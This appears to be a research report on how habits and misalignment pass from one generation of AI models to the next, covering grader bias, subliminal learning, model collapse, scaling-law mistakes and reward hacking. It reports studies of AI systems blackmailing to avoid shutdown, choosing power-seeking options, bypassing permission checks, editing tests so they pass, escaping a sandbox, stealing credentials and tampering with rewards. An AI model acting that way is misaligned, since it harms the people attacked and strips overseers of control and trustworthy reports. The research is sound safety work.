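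Grading can reinforce the effect of synthetic data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and another on Gemini 1.5's answers to the same prompts. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the two students against each other. Each judge tended to favour the student trained on its own answers. On average, a student's win rate with its teacher as the judge was about 24% above the mean of its win rates with the two judges. The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training, but there was almost none between GPT-4o and a Llama model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, also found that one older model tended to favour its successors.

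Other studies found little or no such bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models respond safely in situations involving children, found no strong sign that leading models graded models from their own families more leniently. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that had no writing style to recognise, and their self-preference disappeared when they didn't know who had chosen each set. But they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the labels were true.

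According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 scored a transcript less than 0.2 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude had written it. This small effect is reassuring, but the medical study suggests that most of the bias doesn't depend on labels. A successor is therefore probably more likely to inherit a style from AI grading than an opinion about which company's models are best. If so, the effect could be large for essays and advice, but smaller for mathematics problems with known answers, where a grader's taste matters little.

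### Weights from an earlier model

Pretraining is expensive, so developers often build several models from the same pretrained model. The later models start with all of its weights, and any habit stored in those weights remains unless further training changes it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how much of a model's behaviour comes from its pretrained starting point. They looked at 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. They took two pretrained models whose fine-tuned versions had different biases and fine-tuned each separately on its own dataset and on the other's, repeating every combination three times to allow for randomness. Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only fine-tuning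 data. The same was true of versions of two other models that outside developers had fine-tuned.

Some habits do come from fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint makes a model give up an answer it would otherwise get right. Pretrained models almost never did this. In a comparison of training stages, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who returned to the pretrained model would therefore remove this habit, at least until the next round of fine-tuning, but would keep the habits from pretraining.

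### Public text by and about AI

Conversations with AI models, research papers about their failures and stories about robots end up on the web, where developers collect text for pretraining. A habit can spread this way between models from different companies, even if the models share no weights or private data.

Anthropic found a clear example in Claude Opus 4. In an earlier alignment experiment, researchers had given a Claude model fictional instructions involving a chicken company called Jones Foods. They published the model's transcripts without the instructions that explained the fiction, and about 150,000 of these transcripts ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data. An early version of Opus 4 then sometimes acted as if the fiction were real. When a tester used the format of the old transcripts to ask how it was, it wrote that it should prioritize the interests of Jones Foods.

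Anthropic largely corrected this by training Opus 4 on answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that had not learned from the transcripts. Anthropic thought the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly, but it could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment. It also began adding "canary strings" to the transcripts it publishes. These are recognisable markers that let developers exclude a document from training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that early versions of that model also invented Jones Foods instructions. One possible explanation is that the two models share an ancestor that was pretrained before the markers were added.

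The Jones Foods transcripts caused a peculiar error, but text about AI might also shape how a model behaves in general. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The four main versions had the same design and differed in the text about AI that they learned from:

- One used ordinary web text.
- One used the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures.
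- One used ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, making up about 1% of the total.
- One used ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave well.

The researchers then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could either give it the goals their developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none to match the second set.

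| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Examples of aligned AI had a much larger effect than examples of misaligned AI, and only the aligned examples affected the second set. Their benefit also lasted through fine-tuning. When the researchers instructed the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with examples of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version with ordinary text. The version with extra examples of misaligned AI also did better than the one with ordinary text after fine-tuning, so the harm from those examples didn't last.

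These results come from small models that answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, which now does much to shape leading models. A model that picks the cooperative option in a short scenario might act differently when it has tools and a long task.

Anthropic has reported that in up to 96% of attempts at a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes an experiment that supports part of this claim. The company put a smaller model through a reduced version of its alignment training, and the bad behaviour decreased only slightly. It concluded that the behaviour came largely from the pretrained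 model and that later training had failed to correct it. The experiment doesn't show which pretraining text was responsible.

In one experiment, adding documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. So developers can sometimes remove an inherited tendency, at least when they know about it and can measure it.

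People may also carry habits from one model to the next. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite an experiment in which people who worked with a moderately biased hiring system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. They argue that people's biased decisions then enter the text and feedback used to train the next model, but the experiment did not measure whether the biases reach a later model.

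### Code and experimental decisions

A model that writes training code can pass on the effects of a habit without passing on the habit. Suppose a coding agent tends to write programs that skip files they can't read, and it writes a script to collect pretraining documents. If the script can't read an older format common in Arabic text, the next model will be trained on less Arabic and be worse at it, whether or not it has the same coding habit. A model can also influence its successor by choosing which experiments to run, what to measure and when to abandon an idea.

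A shortcut in code can also become a habit of the next model. *Evolutionary Safety* gives the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check, earns a high score, and saves the method as a reusable skill. If developers train a new model on records of successful work, that model may learn to bypass permissions too. This example is hypothetical, and there is less direct evidence for this route than for inheritance through text or weights. The goblin investigation shows how closely the models under study can be involved in such work, although in that case Codex helped remove a flaw by making the comparison that identified the faulty reward.

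### Tests written by models

The tests a model writes can determine whether developers notice a habit in its successor, even though the tests don't put the habit there. If a model treats excessive praise as normal politeness, its tests may not check for flattery. Developers could then choose a flattering version of the next model because it does well on everything the tests do check.

Models already write important tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 4,174 questions that Tice and colleagues used to measure misalignment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. Neither example shows that a test missed a flaw.

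### Accidental and deliberate transfer

All of these routes can work without any model trying to influence its successors. The closest reported behaviour to deliberate transfer is in Pearl (2026), *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, which describes an unreleased OpenAI model that left instructions for later instances of itself, though not for a new generation of models.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

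Filtering works best when a habit leaves a recognisable mark in text. Developers can search fine-tuning data for "goblin" and exclude published transcripts that contain a canary string. Broader filters remove more useful material. The filter Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents, yet it reduced misalignment less than adding examples of well-behaved AI did. Using both was about as effective as adding the examples alone.

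A word filter can't find a habit that has no particular vocabulary, such as agreeing too readily. Another model can look for such habits in the text, but it may miss the ones it shares. Filtering may also fail to stop subliminal learning.

Filtering can't stop a habit from spreading through grades, because scores contain no text to remove. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's preference for an animal could reach a student through the judge's choices between lists of numbers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found a similar but very small effect from scores alone. It detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so using unrelated judges may help more than filtering. The choice of judges also affects ordinary grading. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the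 make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

Filtering also does not change existing weights, so removing a habit stored there requires further training or a return to an earlier version. People or independent systems have to review the work itself to find errors in code, experimental choices and tests.

Even a perfect filter has to be ready before training begins. OpenAI learned which words to remove only after GPT-5.5 had started training, when the model's fine-tuning data already contained them.

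## Do inherited traits grow, hold or fade over many generations?

GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, but a reward signal had been encouraging the habit. Comparing two models also can't show what happens to a trait over many generations, so researchers have planted traits in small models and had each model train the next for ten or twenty generations. In some of these experiments, the traits spread through data in which nobody could see them.

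### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, a *system prompt* (instructions that come before a conversation) in which they told it that it loved owls. They had this "teacher" model continue 30,000 lists of numbers, discarded every answer that broke the required format, and kept 10,000 of the rest, which contained only digits, spaces and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the "student", on these lists without the owl prompt. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no owl prompt showed no comparable change.

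Misalignment spread the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students and 0% for the original GPT-4.1.

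Developers rarely train models on lists of random numbers, but they do train them on reasoning. The researchers therefore had the misaligned teacher reason through school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with the right answer that another model judged free of misalignment, and discarded the other 56%. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

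The filters do not seem to have missed faint references to owls or violence. A model that had to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance, and putting the same examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. The number lists also had little or no effect on most other types of model, which would be surprising if they contained a readable message.

### Why the student needs the same starting model

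Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. Its answer to a question about owls depends only on *a*, and its answer to a number task is *a* + *b*. Training on owl text raises the teacher's *a* to 1.2, so its answer to the number task rises from 2 to 2.2. A student with the original weights is then trained to copy that answer. Both weights affect the answer equally, so gradient descent raises each to 1.1. The student has picked up half of the teacher's change in *a* without seeing a question about owls. In a model that used other weights for the number task, copying the teacher's numbers would not have this effect.

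Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, its weights will almost always move partly in the direction the teacher's did, and never in the opposite direction. Real training takes many steps and uses filtered data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer in practice. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only two different models the researchers found that passed preferences to each other. This fits the theorem, because an OpenAI developer has said that they share a starting point.

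Later work examined the models' *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model reads text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the activations can push the model towards a particular trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt about loving an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that training a student on numbers the teacher wrote under that prompt gives the student a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference for the animal.

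This helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither subliminal learning nor adding the vector directly to the model Qwen produced a preference. Different models also represent the same animal with different vectors, which explains why the number lists seldom work across models.

### How fragile the effect is

Attempts to repeat the experiment on models with public weights have had mixed results. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in the French model Ministral. Results in Qwen also varied by trait. Training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump raised the share of answers mentioning him from about 0.06% to 78%, but numbers meant to promote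 elephants, dogs and tigers made Qwen name those animals less often.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use *low-rank fine-tuning*, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the size of the add-on. Subliminal learning was weak with very small add-ons, stronger with mid-sized ones and weak again with large ones. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. If a company updates all of a model's weights when it makes a successor, traits may not spread through number-like data. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell which method produced the GPT-4.1 results.

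Nief and colleagues also found that a student may show the trait only under the system prompt it had during training. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 13% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%.

Traits seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites earlier work in which this happened when the teacher's answers covered a broad range of subjects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also took an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers and selected the examples that best matched a prompt describing a flattering or misaligned assistant. Training on these examples passed the trait to different student models, although the original teacher had written none of the text. This is closer to ordinary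 development, in which models often choose the training examples for other models.

Hu and colleagues also built a tool that searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. On number lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for an animal, it recovered a prompt naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It sometimes recovered the trait from data that had no effect on a normal student. The trait did appear when the researchers changed how they trained the student, so data that leave one student unchanged may still affect another.

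### Ten generations of owls

All of these experiments stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 90 examples that praised owls. Each of these teachers produced 30,000 number lists. They discarded any output that contained letters and used the rest to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Qwen. That student generated the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on. Only the first model in each lineage trained on text about owls.

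At each generation, the researchers asked 20 questions that required choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original Qwen mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The researchers also calculated how training on owl text had shifted the activations of the other two lineages' teachers, then measured how far each student's activations had moved in the same direction. The table combines the three lineages.

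| Generation | Owl mentions with the usual system prompt | Owl mentions with no system prompt | Shift in activations, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 1% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0% | about 58% |

The largest loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps, mentions fell by an average of about 10% per generation, though the losses were getting smaller. If the 10% rate held, mentions would halve every six or seven generations and drop below 1% before the fortieth. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the ten generations slightly better than one that falls to zero, but the researchers say ten generations are too few to tell the two apart.

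The result without a system prompt is more worrying for anyone who tests models, because tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, yet their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every question. To test whether this shift could affect answers, the researchers took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and those of the original Qwen, and added it to the original's activations. With no system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. The same procedure with control lineages produced no mentions of owls. The added vector was almost as large as the activations, so the test shows that the student had kept something capable of producing the preference, but it doesn't show that the preference would appear in normal use.

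A developer who didn't already know about the owls probably couldn't have found this shift. The measurement relied on the original owl-loving teachers, and a comparison direction unrelated to owls also gave positive readings.

The three lineages aren't a random sample. The researchers trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. They fixed one of the three seeds in advance and chose the other two because those teachers produced many usable number lists. All eight teachers mentioned owls every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The least productive teacher mostly answered with words instead of numbers, which left only 444 usable examples. Its lineage, which the researchers call "extinguished", never showed the preference.

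The shortage of data can explain most of that failure. When the researchers trained students on only 444 lists from one of the successful teachers, owl mentions fell from 37% to 4%, close to the original model's 2.5% on the same questions. A trait may therefore disappear for reasons unrelated to its strength or to anyone's efforts to remove it. The reported rate of decay applies only to lineages in which the trait survived the first step.

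### When the text shows the trait openly

Advice and web pages can carry more of a model's traits than lists of numbers can, because the model's habits can show in every sentence. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits in this kind of text, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious belief in luck, a mystical tone they call "bliss", and general misalignment. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it makes no further difference.) Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing only if its score rose at least 15 points above the first model's by the fourth cycle or later.

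In their basic experiment, each new model started from the same original model and learned from its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice. The traits mostly held steady or faded, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes. When the researchers planted the belief in luck with 24 examples and passed on 40 answers per cycle, it grew until the model wrote little except lucky emojis. With 26 examples, it almost vanished. The researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times with new random seeds, and the trait didn't grow in any of them. In a version meant to resemble training on web documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

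Traits held better when the researchers passed on more data. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. Developers use far more data, so a trait that shows openly in the training text may be more likely to hold than to fade.

Traits that hold steady are still a concern. In the earlier model of a lineage, their removal rate is zero, so they would accumulate even if none grew stronger.

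Roe and colleagues found one method that made traits grow fairly reliably. *Direct preference optimization* trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Here, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each cycle continued from the latest model's weights instead of starting again from the original's. Luck and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The text usually stayed fairly coherent, though its sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model, most of the growth disappeared, and in the one case where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second cycle.

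The difference makes sense because copying an answer reproduces a trait at about the same strength or weakens it, while this method rewards being more like the latest model and less like the original, which pushes the trait in the same direction every time. The method is somewhat artificial, since the newest model's answer is always preferred. Real users don't follow that rule, but they may consistently prefer answers that agree with them, so the researchers consider flattery a natural candidate for growth. They suggest that developers limit the number of successive rounds of preference training.

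### Losing what is rare

*Model collapse* is the loss of rare content over successive generations of models trained on model output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by repeatedly fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on its own text. The model also began to repeat phrases within ten generations.

Chance alone can cause much of the loss. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model that has learned the exact frequency of every word writes another 30,000. The chance that the rare word never appears in the new text is (1 − 1/30,000)^30,000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from that text, it cannot recover the word. A word that appeared ten times in the original has less than a one in 20,000 chance of vanishing at that step.

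Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how many rare words survive over generations of training. The experiment used a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, and the starting text came from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. By the twelfth generation, a lineage that trained only on its own output was writing phrases such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids". Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m and text from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of the original rare words still present in the training text at the end.

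| New human text in each generation | Simple model, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

In both cases, adding human text made the decline level off. OPT-125m probably lost less because every generation restarted from its pretrained weights, which already contained many of the rare words. When Le kept all the earlier training text and added each generation's output to it, the simple model's lineage lost none of its rare words. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that accumulating data this way avoids collapse. AI companies still have their original human text, so they can avoid the worst case as long as they keep using it.

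Researchers still disagree about how harmful smaller amounts of synthetic data are, partly because they define collapse differently. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion can cause collapse and that collapse is generally considered irreversible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, which is different from a lineage getting worse each generation. New human text can bring back a lost word, so collapse is irreversible only while no outside data enters.

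Human text also goes out of date. Le gives a formula for the share of facts that a lineage will eventually have right:

f / (1 − (1 − f) × c × (1 − v))

Here f is the chance that new human text supplies a given fact, c is the chance that copying preserves the fact if new text doesn't supply it, and v is the chance that the fact changes between generations. If f is 0.3 and c is 0.95, the lineage's accuracy settles at about 90% when facts never change and 75% when a tenth of them change each generation. In an experiment with 2,000 invented facts, models that inherited their predecessors' weights kept more facts than models that didn't when nothing changed, but gave more outdated answers when the facts did change.

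Copying may also lose rare behaviours. This could remove an occasional bad habit, but also a rarely used safeguard, such as refusing an unusual dangerous request. None of these experiments measured whether this happens.

### A bug that returned in every generation

Some apparent collapse comes from how an experiment's script is written. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained the small language model StableLM-2 on its own text for three generations, and the share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 98% to 15%. When they changed one line of the script, the share fell only to 95%.

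The line set the random seed for vLLM, a program that runs language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by its number, and picks the token with the largest result. The script gave every request the same seed, so all of them used the same random numbers. If a token's random number for the third position was tiny, that token was likely to appear there in thousands of unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts made the token more probable in that position, and the next generation used the same seed. By the third generation, a single phrase appeared in almost every text.

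Seven models from five families lost much of their variety this way. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original weights, so the damage passed on only through the text. Using a new seed for each generation, or a different one for each request, prevented the rapid loss. But correcting the seeds after three generations didn't fully repair the StableLM-2 model, which still opened 46% of its texts with the favoured phrase.

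Liu and Han show that no test of one text at a time could reveal this flaw before any retraining, because each text is then a valid random sample from the model. They also found signs of the same flaw in data from a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. Without the flaw, five of the eight models they studied drifted slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations while their variety scores stayed high.

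The bug had much the same effect as the preference training in Roe and colleagues' experiments, even though it rewarded nothing. In both cases, something outside the model pushed in the same direction every generation. A steady push can also keep a fading trait from disappearing. If a trait loses 10% of its strength each generation but a faulty process adds five percentage points each time, it will settle at 50%.

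### From small lineages to commercial models

None of these lineages went through a company's full development process, which includes large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning, several teachers and testing before release. Some of the differences should make inherited traits fade faster. Commercial models learn from a great deal of human text, and a model trained from new random weights doesn't share its teacher's starting point, which subliminal learning through numbers seems to need. Other differences could help traits last. Companies often build several models on the same pretrained weights, use more synthetic data than any of these experiments did, and reuse environments that may reward the same habit again.

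The experiments also follow traits that researchers planted deliberately, and most were strong enough to measure easily. The results therefore give some idea of how long a trait lasts, but not of how many new traits arise in each generation. They also may not show when a trait is gone. Vo and colleagues stopped while the student models still mentioned owls under the usual system prompt, so nobody yet knows whether a model that never mentions owls could still pass on the preference for them.

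## Which flaws does performance feedback remove?

The researchers who planted a love of owls in small models did not reject students for doing badly on a benchmark. AI companies do reject or repair versions that score badly, and this *performance feedback* can remove inherited flaws that nobody was looking for. Its effect depends on what a flaw does to the scores:

- A flaw that lowers a score gives developers a reason to fix it, although they may take years to notice.
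- A flaw that changes no score stays until someone looks for it directly or happens to replace the part that contains it.
- A flaw that raises a score spreads, because training and developers both favour the models that have it.
- A flaw that distorts the measurement protects other flaws, including some that would otherwise have lowered a score.

The same flaw can affect an AI system's score differently at different companies. For example, flattery lowers the score if the developer tests for it, but may raise it if the developer relies on users' ratings.

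### Flaws that lower a score

One expensive mistake was about how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND calculations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) looked for the best balance using models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and concluded that N should grow in proportion to C^0.73 and D only to C^0.27. A developer following this rule with ten times the computing power would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text.

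This advice influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). The first four models in the table were trained on very little text for their size.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
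| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The correction came in March 2022, 26 months after the advice, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with as much computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

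The mistake had kept scores lower than they could have been all along, but nobody had trained the better models that would have shown this. Larger models kept beating smaller ones, which seemed to support the advice. Developers could see what they were losing only after someone paid to train a large model without following the advice.

Tracing the cause took another two years. Porian and colleagues reproduced the original method and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent for model size after each change, on one of their two datasets.

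| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the calculations in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to the length of training | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without that schedule | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had first found 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 because they knew that their batches were too large for small models.)

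Each of the three main causes distorted the results more for small models than for large ones. The last layer accounts for only about 10% of the calculations in the study's larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, an initial period in which training takes smaller steps, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Some small models needed less text than that in total but had to keep training until the warm-up ended. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the amount of text needed appeared to grow more slowly with model size than it really does. The large batches also suited small models poorly, since these models got only a few hundred updates.

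Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis using a different method. They started with a formula fitted to the Chinchilla results, left out the weights that handle the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and considered only small models. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but Porian and colleagues found that it made little difference. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still gives a similar explanation, attributing the mistake to measurements from early in training. Developers therefore corrected the mistake without knowing its cause, and anyone who relies on the wrong explanation could repeat the mistake in a new setting.

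Flaws with smaller effects can take longer to find. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a bias in one of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had introduced four years earlier. The method is to train models of different sizes with the same amount of computing power, fit a parabola to their losses, and take the size at its lowest point as the best. But the true curve is not a parabola, so the method can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. With the data that Meta published for its Llama 3 models, it recommends about 60% more training text than a more exact method. On a training run the size of Meta's largest, this would waste about 6.5% of the computing power, or about $1.4 million. Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used the method.

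Larger mistakes may remain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, whose best ratio of text to weights differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100 at the largest scales. Many developers now deliberately depart from the supposed best ratio because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,875 tokens per weight. The ratio still matters for the largest models, which are the most expensive to retrain.

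### Flaws that change no score

Hoffmann and colleagues' work also contained a mistake that no model's score revealed. One of their three methods fitted a formula to the losses of all their models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that this formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, although the other two methods supported about 20. The fitting program had averaged the models' errors instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit.

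Chinchilla was unaffected, because its developers had trained it with 20 tokens per weight. But the mistake lasted two years, and other researchers used the faulty numbers in theories of why larger models do better and in calculations of how to balance training costs against running costs. One clue was the precision of an exponent, which the paper gave as between 0.454 and 0.455. Estimating it that precisely would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the results of 240 models from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. One of the original researchers then confirmed the cause.

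Unless someone checks for it, a flaw that changes no score disappears only when developers replace the part containing it for another reason. If they replace a randomly chosen tenth of their training code in each generation, about half of such flaws in the original code will be gone after seven generations, though the new code will have introduced others.

Feedback is also nearly useless if a flaw's effect is much smaller than the random variation in a score. Suppose a developer compares two versions, one of which has a flaw, and keeps whichever scores higher. Random variation in each score has a standard deviation of one point. If the flaw lowers the score by two points, the developer picks the version without it 92% of the time. If it lowers the score by a tenth of a point, the developer does so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Biologists have studied the same difficulty in selection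 against mutations with weak effects.

### Flaws that raise a score

Reward hacking raises a model's score by definition, so training makes it more common. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it can edit the test file. Its honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and in 1% of attempts it edits the tests so that they always pass. Its developers then repeatedly train it to imitate its successful attempts. If its honest work gets no better, it cheats in about 5% of attempts after one round, 20% after two and 56% after three. The odds of cheating grow fivefold each round because cheating succeeds five times as often as honest work. The average score also rises, so the model appears to be getting better at programming.

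Developers can stop this trick by protecting the file. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a shortcut on one task can turn into a general habit of producing whatever the evaluator rewards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an example in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly.

Later experiments support this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment clearly rose when models began to hack their rewards, with no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to hack. The effect depended on how the instructions described the hacking. When they presented it as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models behaved about as well afterwards as those that had never hacked. This may be because a model with permission to hack learns to do it without also learning to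 ignore what people want. Training a model beforehand on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection, even though the model then expressed that belief.

An experiment at Anthropic more closely resembled how commercial models are trained. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) took a model in the same class as Claude Opus and trained it in 80 of the company's environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

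But the same model seemed aligned in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and wrote that its misalignment would be very hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests. Anthropic tries to keep hackable environments out of its normal training, so this experiment shows what could happen if those efforts failed, not what usually happens.

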